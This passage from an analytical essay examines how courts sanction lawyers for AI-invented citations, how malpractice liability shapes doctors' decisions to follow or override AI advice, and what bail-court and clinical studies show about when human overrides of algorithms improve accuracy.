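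Advice can also become binding without a regulator. If a hospital copies "document the rationale" into its employment terms, it can dismiss a doctor who doesn't. An accrediting body can require hospitals to have such a policy, and a hospital that wants to keep its accreditation will then enforce it. A malpractice insurer can make documentation a condition of cover and refuse to pay when a doctor has left the record blank. The same advice could therefore bind doctors at one hospital but not at another.

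Courts can act more directly than professional bodies because they control what people may file. Their handling of invented citations is the best-documented example of what happens to a professional norm when people ignore it.

### Invented citations in England

Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, which in legal work usually means producing cases that don't exist or quotations that no judge wrote. Lawyers had a duty to check for these errors long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she believes, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis in law. English lawyers must work competently and not mislead the court.

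*Ayinde* joined two English cases. In the first, a junior barrister acting for a homeless man relied on five authorities that did not exist, one of which carried the citation number of a real judgment about a charity's liability for business rates. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim against a bank filed research that his client had done with AI tools. Of its 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client's side had attributed one fake decision to the judge considering the application, and the court took this as a sign that nobody had intended to deceive her.

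The court said it can respond to lawyers who fail in this duty by criticising them publicly, making them pay costs, striking out the case, referring them to their regulator, starting contempt proceedings (with up to two years in prison) or sending the papers to the police. It added that public criticism alone will rarely be enough. It referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also found grounds to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister, who denied using AI and could not explain where the cases had come from. It chose not to begin them, partly because she was so junior and partly because others might have failed to supervise her.

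The Bar Council, the solicitors' regulator and the barristers' regulator had all published warnings to English lawyers by January 2024. But the court concluded that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient", and warned heads of chambers and managing partners that judges in future cases would ask what they had done to ensure compliance.

The *Ayinde* judgment doesn't seem to have solved the problem either. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an Upper Tribunal panel of immigration judges reported a "considerable increase" in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, after *Ayinde* was widely publicised. The tribunal therefore changed its claim form for judicial review. A legal representative must now sign a statement of truth that every authority cited exists, can be found at the citation given and supports the proposition it is cited for. Anyone whose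 signed statement is wrong should ordinarily expect to be referred to their regulator.

The form created no new duty, but it makes the old one much harder to overlook. It sensibly asks about the citations rather than AI. One of the advisers before the panel had "unequivocally" denied using a language model to draft his grounds of appeal. He later concluded that he had probably clicked on the AI mode of a Google search without realising what it was. If the form had asked whether he had used AI, he would have answered no in good faith, and the invented case would have gone through. The lack of specific AI guidance from his regulator did not help him, because its code already barred advisers from recklessly misleading a tribunal.

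A signature doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the document. Solicitor News describes a 2026 case in which a solicitor had signed a statement of truth on one of the documents at issue. The judge called the conduct "inexcusable on the part of a professionally qualified lawyer".

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed a wider set of rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, the council wants professional regulators to take the lead, supported by a new Practice Direction that sets out the courts' expectations and the sanctions for misuse. It rejected a general duty to declare the use of AI. Lawyers would instead have to name a professional who takes responsibility for each document, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final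 Report On Use Of AI* (2026) explains. Witnesses of fact would face a stricter rule, and would have to declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. The stricter rule makes sense because a witness's memory can't be looked up the way a citation can.

### Sanctions in the United States

The first famous American case was *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, a New York federal court imposed a $5,000 penalty over a filing that contained ten fabricated decisions, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. His database has become the standard count of such cases.

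The same court imposed much harsher sanctions in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did the brief he filed after that. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The heavier penalty arguably fell on the client, who had relied on the lawyer to read the cases.

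*Flycatcher* also shows that breaching Rule 11 isn't always enough for sanctions. The judge held that the lawyer would have broken the rule merely by submitting cases he hadn't read. But because she was acting on her own initiative, she could sanction him only if she found subjective bad faith. She found it because he knew, or consciously avoided learning, that the cases were invalid. A judge acting on her own initiative would find it harder to sanction a lawyer who honestly doesn't know that chatbots invent things.

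That excuse gets weaker as more cases are reported. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him for discipline, after he filed a murder appeal containing police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. He told the justices that he had expected "a bulletproof summary". One justice asked him whether he watched the news, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*.

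Using a specialist product is no defence. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those products have surely changed since, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court warned in *Farris* that the risk persists even with trusted providers. The lawyer in that case had admitted using a product from an established legal publisher.

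How a lawyer responds after being caught matters a great deal. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practice before it for six months and made similar remarks. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach over one brief. She fined two of them $3,000 and spared the third, who had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

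Vaquill's analysis of Charlotin's data gives a rough idea of the typical penalty. Of 587 American entries that involved a lawyer by October 2026, 158 recorded a sum of more than one dollar, and the median of those sums was $3,000. That is less than the *Mata* lawyers had to pay three years earlier. About one entry in five recorded a professional sanction. The harshest penalties have become much more severe, with default judgments, suspensions and one award of $110,204.38, but the typical penalty is still a modest payment or a rebuke.

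American courts disagree about whether to add a rule specific to AI. The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a requirement that every lawyer file a certificate about AI, while the Ninth imposed a two-year certification duty only on a firm it had sanctioned. The UNC Law Library notes that at least one state has amended its court rules to require verification in filings that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited".

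Judges have also relied on AI drafts that nobody properly checked. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Both later told Senator Chuck Grassley that a member of their staff had used a chatbot in drafting and that the draft had gone out without the usual review. Rule 11 applies to people who sign filings, not to judges who sign orders, so in practice the parties have to catch a judge's errors. If they don't, a party may be bound by an order that has no basis. That is presumably why, in *Judges On AI* (2026), Judge William Matthewman urges his colleagues to vet how their staff use these tools.

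### What a rising count shows

The database held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. Most of the American entries (885) concern people without a lawyer, to whom professional codes don't apply. Entries involving lawyers are a better test of professional norms. By Vaquill's count, these rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

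Charlotin's numbers don't establish that the duty to check is failing. He counts only decisions in which a court addressed hallucinated material, and he warns that he doesn't track fake citations beyond those. The count therefore depends on how many lawyers use AI, how many of those fail to check, how often somebody notices, and how often a judge then writes about it. The number of lawyers using AI has certainly risen. Detection has very likely risen too, now that judges and opponents know what to look for and Charlotin himself offers an automated citation checker.

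The number of court decisions about fake cases can rise even as lawyers become more careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that lawyers draft 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain a fake case, and courts catch a quarter of those, which produces 50 decisions. If lawyers draft 60,000 such filings the next year, 1% contain a fake case, and courts catch half of those, there are 300 decisions, six times as many, even though the share of filings with a fake case has halved.

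Delay also distorts the count. Of the two cases that came before the Upper Tribunal in late 2025, one concerned grounds written in March, before *Ayinde*, and the other a claim lodged less than three weeks after it. They therefore provide little evidence of how lawyers behaved once they had had time to absorb the judgment.

The count refutes the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 suspicion that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, an assumption Willison (2025) describes as naive. Despite a binding duty, fines and public embarrassment, hundreds of lawyers a year still cite cases they haven't read. Social Science Space rightly notes that these filings are a tiny share of American litigation. But nobody knows how many fake citations went unnoticed, or how many lawyers checked theirs because they feared being sanctioned or embarrassed too.

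A court could find out how common false citations are with fairly little work by drawing a random sample of filings each year, looking up every citation and publishing the share that are false. To learn whether lawyers who use AI are getting more careful, the court would also need to know which of those filings were drafted with AI.

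## How does liability affect whether professionals follow AI advice?

A patient who is harmed can sue the doctor even if no statute or professional code governs how doctors use AI advice. Doctors know this, so malpractice law can push them towards or away from following an AI recommendation.

### Negligence and the usual treatment

To win a negligence case, a patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that her conduct fell below the standard for a doctor in her specialty with the resources she had, and that this caused his injury. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example gives the full dose of blood thinner when the system recommended half, and the patient bleeds. If competent doctors would have given the full dose, she was not negligent. If no competent doctor would have, she probably was, but the patient must still show that the half dose would have prevented the bleeding.

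Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) apply this to AI advice in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, a system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be usual or unusual, the advice may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may follow or reject it. This gives eight cases, assuming that only one of the two doses works and that a doctor who rejects one gives the other.

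| The system's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, correct | No harm, no liability | Harm, liability likely |
| Usual dose, wrong | Harm, liability unlikely | No harm, no liability |
| Unusual dose, correct | No harm, no liability | Harm, liability unlikely |
| Unusual dose, wrong | Harm, liability likely | No harm, no liability |

Liability is likely only when the doctor gives the unusual dose, whether or not the system recommended it. A doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would therefore give the usual dose every time and use the system just to confirm it. Gerke still held this view six years later, telling Medical Economics (2025) that for now "the safest way to use AI is as a confirmatory tool".

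In the third row, the doctor is legally safer ignoring the system, even though it has correctly identified that the woman needs unusual care. This is bad for patients like her, because these are the cases where the system could most improve on ordinary care.

The table applies to cases with one usual treatment. Where competent doctors differ, as they might over the blood thinner, neither choice is likely to make the doctor liable. The legal pressure to follow usual care is strongest where doctors all give much the same treatment.

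If enough competent doctors start following a system's unusual advice, following it becomes acceptable, and rejecting it might eventually become negligent. According to HealthExec, Price and his co-authors expected doctors to be able to use AI advice as a defence well before courts held them liable for rejecting it. This order is plausible because American courts often protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession. That could help early adopters at first, and later the doctors who keep to the older practice.

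Courts have given little guidance so far. Stanford HAI (2024) described the case law on AI in healthcare as sparse, and said few injury claims had led to judicial opinions. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reported that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. A doctor can't yet tell from those claims how a court would treat her for following or rejecting AI advice.

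### How mock jurors judge doctors

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the analysis in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020, they asked about 2,000 American adults to each judge one version of the invented ovarian cancer case. The system recommended either the usual dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score suggests a lower risk of liability.

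*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. It included the doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
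|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the usual dose, as advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the usual dose, against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Price and colleagues' analysis implies that only the dose should affect how a doctor is judged. But in a 2020 study, participants scored the doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI system had recommended the dose given, whichever dose it was, and only 0.68 points higher when the dose was the usual one. They gave a higher score to a doctor who followed the system's advice to give five times the usual dose than to one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose.

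The pattern held among Americans in 2023, but it was much weaker. The system's agreement now added 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure, and the usual dose added 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the result replicated. The pattern did, but the size of the effect also matters to a doctor deciding how much to worry. The two surveys worded the question somewhat differently, so the drop doesn't prove that the public has become less impressed by AI.

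German doctors were the most lenient group and rated following the advice about equally reasonable at either dose. If court experts think the same way, German law may do less to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice than the 2019 analysis suggests. But only 248 German doctors took part, all from academic hospitals, and they may have less courtroom experience than the experts judges appoint.

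Hindsight may explain part of these results. The patient always came to harm, so a doctor who rejected the advice appeared to have rejected good advice. Participants might have judged a doctor just as harshly for ignoring a correct warning from a colleague, but neither experiment included a human adviser for comparison.

Radiologists face a similar penalty when they miss something that AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI. That share fell to 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the system had found it. The AI result therefore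 shifted opinion much more when it contradicted the radiologist than when it matched.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the defence. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to one third if participants were told the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it labels normal that are actually abnormal). A hospital that measures its AI's errors may therefore be able to protect its doctors in court, if the judge admits the figures.

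The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When he had read the scan once, with the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When he had read it first without the AI's result and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. His conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions.

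The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was used, so the independent first reading seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. It isn't clear whether participants gave the radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming his own view first. Either way, requiring a separate first reading as part of a duty to check might protect radiologists as well as patients, although it would leave less time for other scans.

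Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State Health News (*How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026) that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because, if they are wrong, the disagreement "will be used against you". He added that this caution leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

Unlike real jurors, these participants did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. All of these experiments measure how people blame doctors after harm has happened, so they don't show that doctors change their decisions to avoid that blame.

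### What doctors expect to happen

Interviews give some idea of how doctors would respond, although they may not do what they say. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. One physician, quoted in the title, said that as the prescriber they would bear all the responsibility.

All but one of the physicians would look at the AI's recommendation last, after reviewing the patient, reaching an initial decision, and comparing it with professional guidelines. This is very close to the confirmatory use that the 2019 analysis predicts and to the double reading that mock jurors preferred. Fear of liability may not be the only reason, because the physicians also worried about losing their skills and overlooking the patient.

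Many of the physicians were unsure whether using the tool would create evidence against them. American electronic records already store when a doctor clicks to acknowledge a warning about a drug's serious risks. The physicians feared that opening an AI explanation or ticking a feedback box might also count as evidence, and some would avoid these features. One would report an error by emailing the medical director instead of using the tool's form. Fear of liability could keep developers from hearing about errors they need to fix.

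To protect themselves, the physicians wanted to see the hospital's own guidelines next to the recommendation, and almost all wanted to consult a colleague and record the advice. But one had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician who departed from the guidelines was liable for harm to the patient despite having consulted a colleague.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own networks. But British general practitioners raised similar worries in the survey *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*. One expected lawsuits for not ordering "a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

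### Following advice that is probably wrong

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But a doctor can distrust the AI's advice and still follow it if she would face greater liability for a mistake made by overriding the advice than for one made by following it.

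*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person who receives a recommendation and chooses between a cautious action and a risky one. A recommendation of caution helps her by giving her information about the danger. It also becomes a reference point, so if she takes the risk and things go badly, she suffers an extra personal penalty for having departed from it. That penalty might be a lawsuit or an audit, or it might be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss from a reference point more strongly than an equal gain.

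In the blood thinner case, the half dose is the cautious action. Let *p* be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the patient would bleed seriously on the full dose, after she has taken the system's advice into account. Let *A* be the harm of giving half to a patient who would have tolerated the full dose, and *B* the harm of giving the full dose to one who bleeds. The expected harm is *p* × *B* for the full dose and (1 − *p*) × *A* for the half dose. The full dose is therefore better for the patient whenever *p* is below

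*A* / (*A* + *B*).

If a bleed after overriding the system costs the doctor an extra *D*, she gives the full dose only when *p* is below

*A* / (*A* + *B* + *D*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 4, *B* is 6 and *p* is 30%. The full dose has an expected harm of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the half dose 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so she should give the full dose. Now let *D* be 6. The total for the full dose becomes 0.3 × (6 + 6) = 3.6, which is more than 2.8, so she gives the half dose. She follows the recommendation even though she believes there is a 70% chance that it is wrong for this patient, and his expected harm rises from 1.8 to 2.8. Any *D* above about 3.3 would change her decision.

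The extra cost matters most in uncertain cases. A doctor who is sure the patient won't bleed has no reason to fear that cost, but one who puts the chance of bleeding between 25% and 40% changes her decision because of it. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a recommendation can make decisions worse on average than no recommendation, because the doctor stops acting on what she alone knows.

They expect the pressure to favour caution, because a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer. The radiology experiments fit this, since mock jurors punished a radiologist for dismissing a finding that turned out to be real. The model doesn't establish how large *D* is for practising doctors, though. Based on the 2019 analysis, *D* should be small for a doctor who overrides the system to give usual care.

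One remedy in the paper is to withhold the system's recommendation in borderline cases. A sepsis system designed by Shashikumar and colleagues in 2021 can already return "I don't know". But when the system hides a risk score, a doctor who isn't afraid to depart from its advice loses useful information. A patient's lawyer might also ask why the hospital hid the score.

### Safe harbours, shared liability and protected overrides

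Lawmakers could instead create a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from liability if they meet stated conditions. For example, a statute could provide that a doctor who follows an approved AI protocol isn't negligent. She could then act on correct but unusual advice without risking a lawsuit. Some physicians whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed already see hospital guidelines as this kind of protection, but a hospital's protocol can't take away a patient's right to sue.

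A safe harbour that covers only following the advice has the same flaw as a penalty for overriding it. In the worked example, suppose the extra cost *D* is removed, but a safe harbour halves what the doctor personally loses by wrongly giving the half dose. Her expected loss from the half dose is then 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 1.8 for the full dose, so she again follows advice she thinks is probably wrong. A patient whom the protocol harms may also be left without compensation. The legal scholars Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau have warned that doctors who routinely defer to AI will gradually lose the skill to notice when it starts to fail.

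Another option is to make hospitals and developers share the liability. Hospitals choose the system and set the workload, and developers know most about its weaknesses, so both can prevent errors that a doctor can't. Employers are already generally liable for their employees' negligence, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which makes claims against the hospital harder. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* suggests that AI companies could be jointly and severally liable, so a patient could recover the full sum from any one of the responsible parties. The article says this might be difficult to administer and offers as an alternative a pool, funded by AI companies, that pays fixed sums for proven harm.

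Proving who caused the harm is the main obstacle to sharing liability in court. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that when nobody can see how a system reached its output, it is hard to tell whether the radiologist or the developer was at fault. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, would treat the doctor and the AI as a single responsible unit. But software can't pay damages, so the law would still have to specify which person or company pays. Price and his co-authors mention the possibility of a no-fault fund like the American one for vaccine injuries. Such a fund avoids the question of blame, but it weakens the incentive to be careful unless it charges more to companies and hospitals with worse records.

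Making the hospital pay for a doctor's errors may not free her to reject the AI's advice. She could still face professional discipline, and the hospital would have a reason to insist that she follow the system.

Protecting documented overrides addresses the doctor's fear more directly. Aiersilan wants hospital protocols to shield clinicians who critically override flawed advice. If such protection cut *D* from 6 to 2 in the worked example, the doctor's expected loss from the full dose would be 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and she would give it. But if writing the justification added 0.5 in time and trouble, the total would be 2.9 and she would go back to the half dose. Requiring a note for accepting the advice as well would remove the difference in paperwork between accepting and overriding, but would create much more of it.

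The physicians' fear about clicks applies to these notes too, because an override note proves that the doctor saw the warning. A promise that the note will protect her is worth little if the patient's lawyer can read it to the jury as an admission. A reasonable override already isn't negligent under existing law, so a statute that protected only reasonable overrides would mostly reassure doctors. To change the outcome of cases, it would have to protect some unreasonable overrides, for instance by making courts accept any recorded reason that wasn't reckless, and the patients harmed by those decisions would bear the losses.

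## When should the person be free to overrule the system?

How much freedom a rule should give people to overrule an AI system depends partly on how often they are right when they do. If doctors' overrides are mostly wrong, protecting the doctors who make them doesn't help patients, and a hospital would do better to hold its doctors to the system's recommendations. The best evidence comes from bail courts and from experiments with doctors.

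### A test for overrides

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as detain or release. If a person rejects the system's answer, exactly one of them is right. A correct override turns an error into a correct decision, and a wrong override does the reverse. Suppose people override the system in a share *v* of all cases and are right in a share *q* of those. They gain *vq* and lose *v*(1 − *q*), so accuracy changes by

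*v*(2*q* − 1).

This is positive only if *q* is above one half.

Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases at each of two hospitals. Staff at the first hospital override it 150 times, correcting 45 errors and creating 105, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. Staff at the second override it 40 times, correcting 30 errors and creating 10, so accuracy rises to 92%. A manager who counted only the errors that staff caught would prefer the first hospital, even though its staff's overrides made decisions worse.

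To break even, a person who overrules the system has to be right half the time. This system errs in 10% of cases, so someone who overruled it at random would be right 10% of the time. To be right half the time, she has to pick out cases in which it errs five times as often as usual. If the developer cuts the error rate to 2%, she has to find cases in which it errs 25 times as often as usual. A rule that allows the right amount of freedom with one version of a product may therefore allow too much with the next.

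Some errors are worse than others. Let *G* be the harm that a correct override prevents and *L* the harm that a wrong one causes. Overriding then helps on balance only if *q* is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

With the harms assumed in the blood thinner example, the threshold for giving the full dose is 60%. The doctor was 70% sure, which exceeds the threshold.

The threshold also depends on whether the override adds a precaution or drops one. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, inferred from radiologists' choices that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. On those values, a radiologist needs to be right only a third of the time when she orders a follow-up after the software flagged nothing, but two thirds of the time when she dismisses something it flagged. A rule could reasonably give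 her more freedom to add a precaution than to drop one.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Measuring *q* requires finding out who was right, and often only one of the two choices reveals that. If a judge releases a defendant whom the system recommended detaining, the court learns whether he returns for trial. If she detains a defendant whom the system recommended releasing, the court can't observe whether he would have returned. Looking only at released defendants doesn't solve the problem, because judges chose them for release.

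When courts assign cases to judges at random, all judges see a similar mix of defendants, so the lenient judges' results show what would have happened to people whom the strict judges jailed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the system recommends release for a large group of low-risk defendants. Strict judges release 80% of them, and 10% of those released miss court or commit a new offence. Lenient judges release 90%, and the rate is 11%. If the trend continues, releasing everyone would raise the rate to 12%, or 12 of every 100 defendants. Strict judges release 80 of those 100, including 8 of the 12, so the other 4 must be among the 20 they detain. The strict judges' overrides are therefore right in 4 cases out of 20, a *q* of 20%, although nobody saw what those 20 people would have done.

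*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this approach on 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age, criminal record and pending charges. It belongs to an older generation of tools, so the results are not evidence about modern AI.

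The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because recommendations to release were far more common, roughly half of all overrides were detentions, and no one can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

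The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release more people would get exactly the same result as the algorithm.

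The judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the rest and similar politics, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else, out on pretrial release, had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as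 race, and the better judges to mental health, substance abuse and money. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this evidence suggestive because the sample of judges is small.

It is hard to give discretion only to the judges who use it well, because individual performance is hard to measure. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and her co-authors found their estimates generally too imprecise to show reliably how any individual judge performed. A hospital that wanted to sort its doctors this way would usually have less data.

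The bail results also don't show that courts should defer to every score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a different pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment, and suggests that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) evaluates the same kind of score and also finds that the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions where the two differed. These results, too, are about an older tool. Randomising who sees a score shows how it changes decisions, but nobody can still observe what a defendant who got cash bail would have done without it.

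### Experts working with AI

Medical researchers can avoid the problem of hidden outcomes by asking independent experts to judge every case. Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced specialists assess each of 324 past patients with chest X-rays. This method measures agreement with experts, which isn't quite the same as being right, but it covers every patient.

They then had 227 professional radiologists read cases from this set, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The AI dated from 2019, so this result is also about an older system. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and hurt when it was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by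 4%.

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, but they made two mistakes. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow slightly raises both the software's estimate and the radiologist's own suspicion that something is there, a radiologist who treats these as separate evidence counts the shadow twice and becomes too sure.

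Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with systems that are now old. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these figures largely reflect how well people choose when to override the AI.

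The first two rows below come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, in which the AI was equally accurate at both tasks. The third comes from a 2026 study of dermatology questions.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 70.8% | about 87.5% | 82.6% |

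People's departures from the AI's answers lowered accuracy by four points with the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, freedom to override is most valuable where the machine is weakest, and it becomes less valuable as machines overtake the people using them.

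The dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with the sources it cited. The paper's counts imply the figure for the model alone, and also that the physicians' final answers were right in 31 cases where the model was wrong, and wrong in 67 where it was right. With more than two options, a physician and the model can disagree and both be wrong, and such overrides don't affect accuracy. Of the overrides that did affect it, the physicians were right in about 32%, well under half.

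Physicians were less likely to override a wrong answer when a source the model cited seemed to support it. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the model then offered a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the model's sources seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and nobody randomised the quality of the sources, but a plausible citation may well lead doctors to abandon exactly the overrides that patients need. The model was Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the best now available.

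In *First, do NOHARM*, a larger experiment with a stronger model, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American generalist physicians write management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. The physicians did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but worse than leading models alone. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have been better than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's answers.

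This suggests that the physicians were much better at adding useful things than at deciding what to leave out. A hospital might therefore let doctors add to an AI's plan freely and ask them for a reason only when they drop something from it. The automated grading was strict about omissions, though, so a physician who left out routine follow-up advice because she took it for granted lost marks.

Other recent trials show much the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but neither arrangement was automatically better than the AI alone. It also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians using language models did better than those without them on several diagnostic measures, although the effects varied a lot and the risk of bias was substantial.

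Taken at face value, these results favour a duty to follow the best models, but they probably understate how good a doctor's overrides are at the bedside, though we can't tell from them by how much. In the dermatology questions and the written consultations, doctor and model had essentially the same text. The doctor could not examine the patient, ring his daughter or notice that he looked much sicker than his chart indicated, so these experiments test overriding where the person has least to contribute.

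### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of such a contribution in 1954. A formula predicts from facts such as age and profession that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. If somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg, it would be silly to stick with the formula, even though it may usually be very accurate.

The example is persuasive because the broken leg is easy to verify, almost settles the question, and is too rare for the formula to include. A medical equivalent might be a patient who says he has stopped taking the drug listed in his record. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting judges override a rule, namely that errors in the data or unusual facts about a case can make the rule unreliable.

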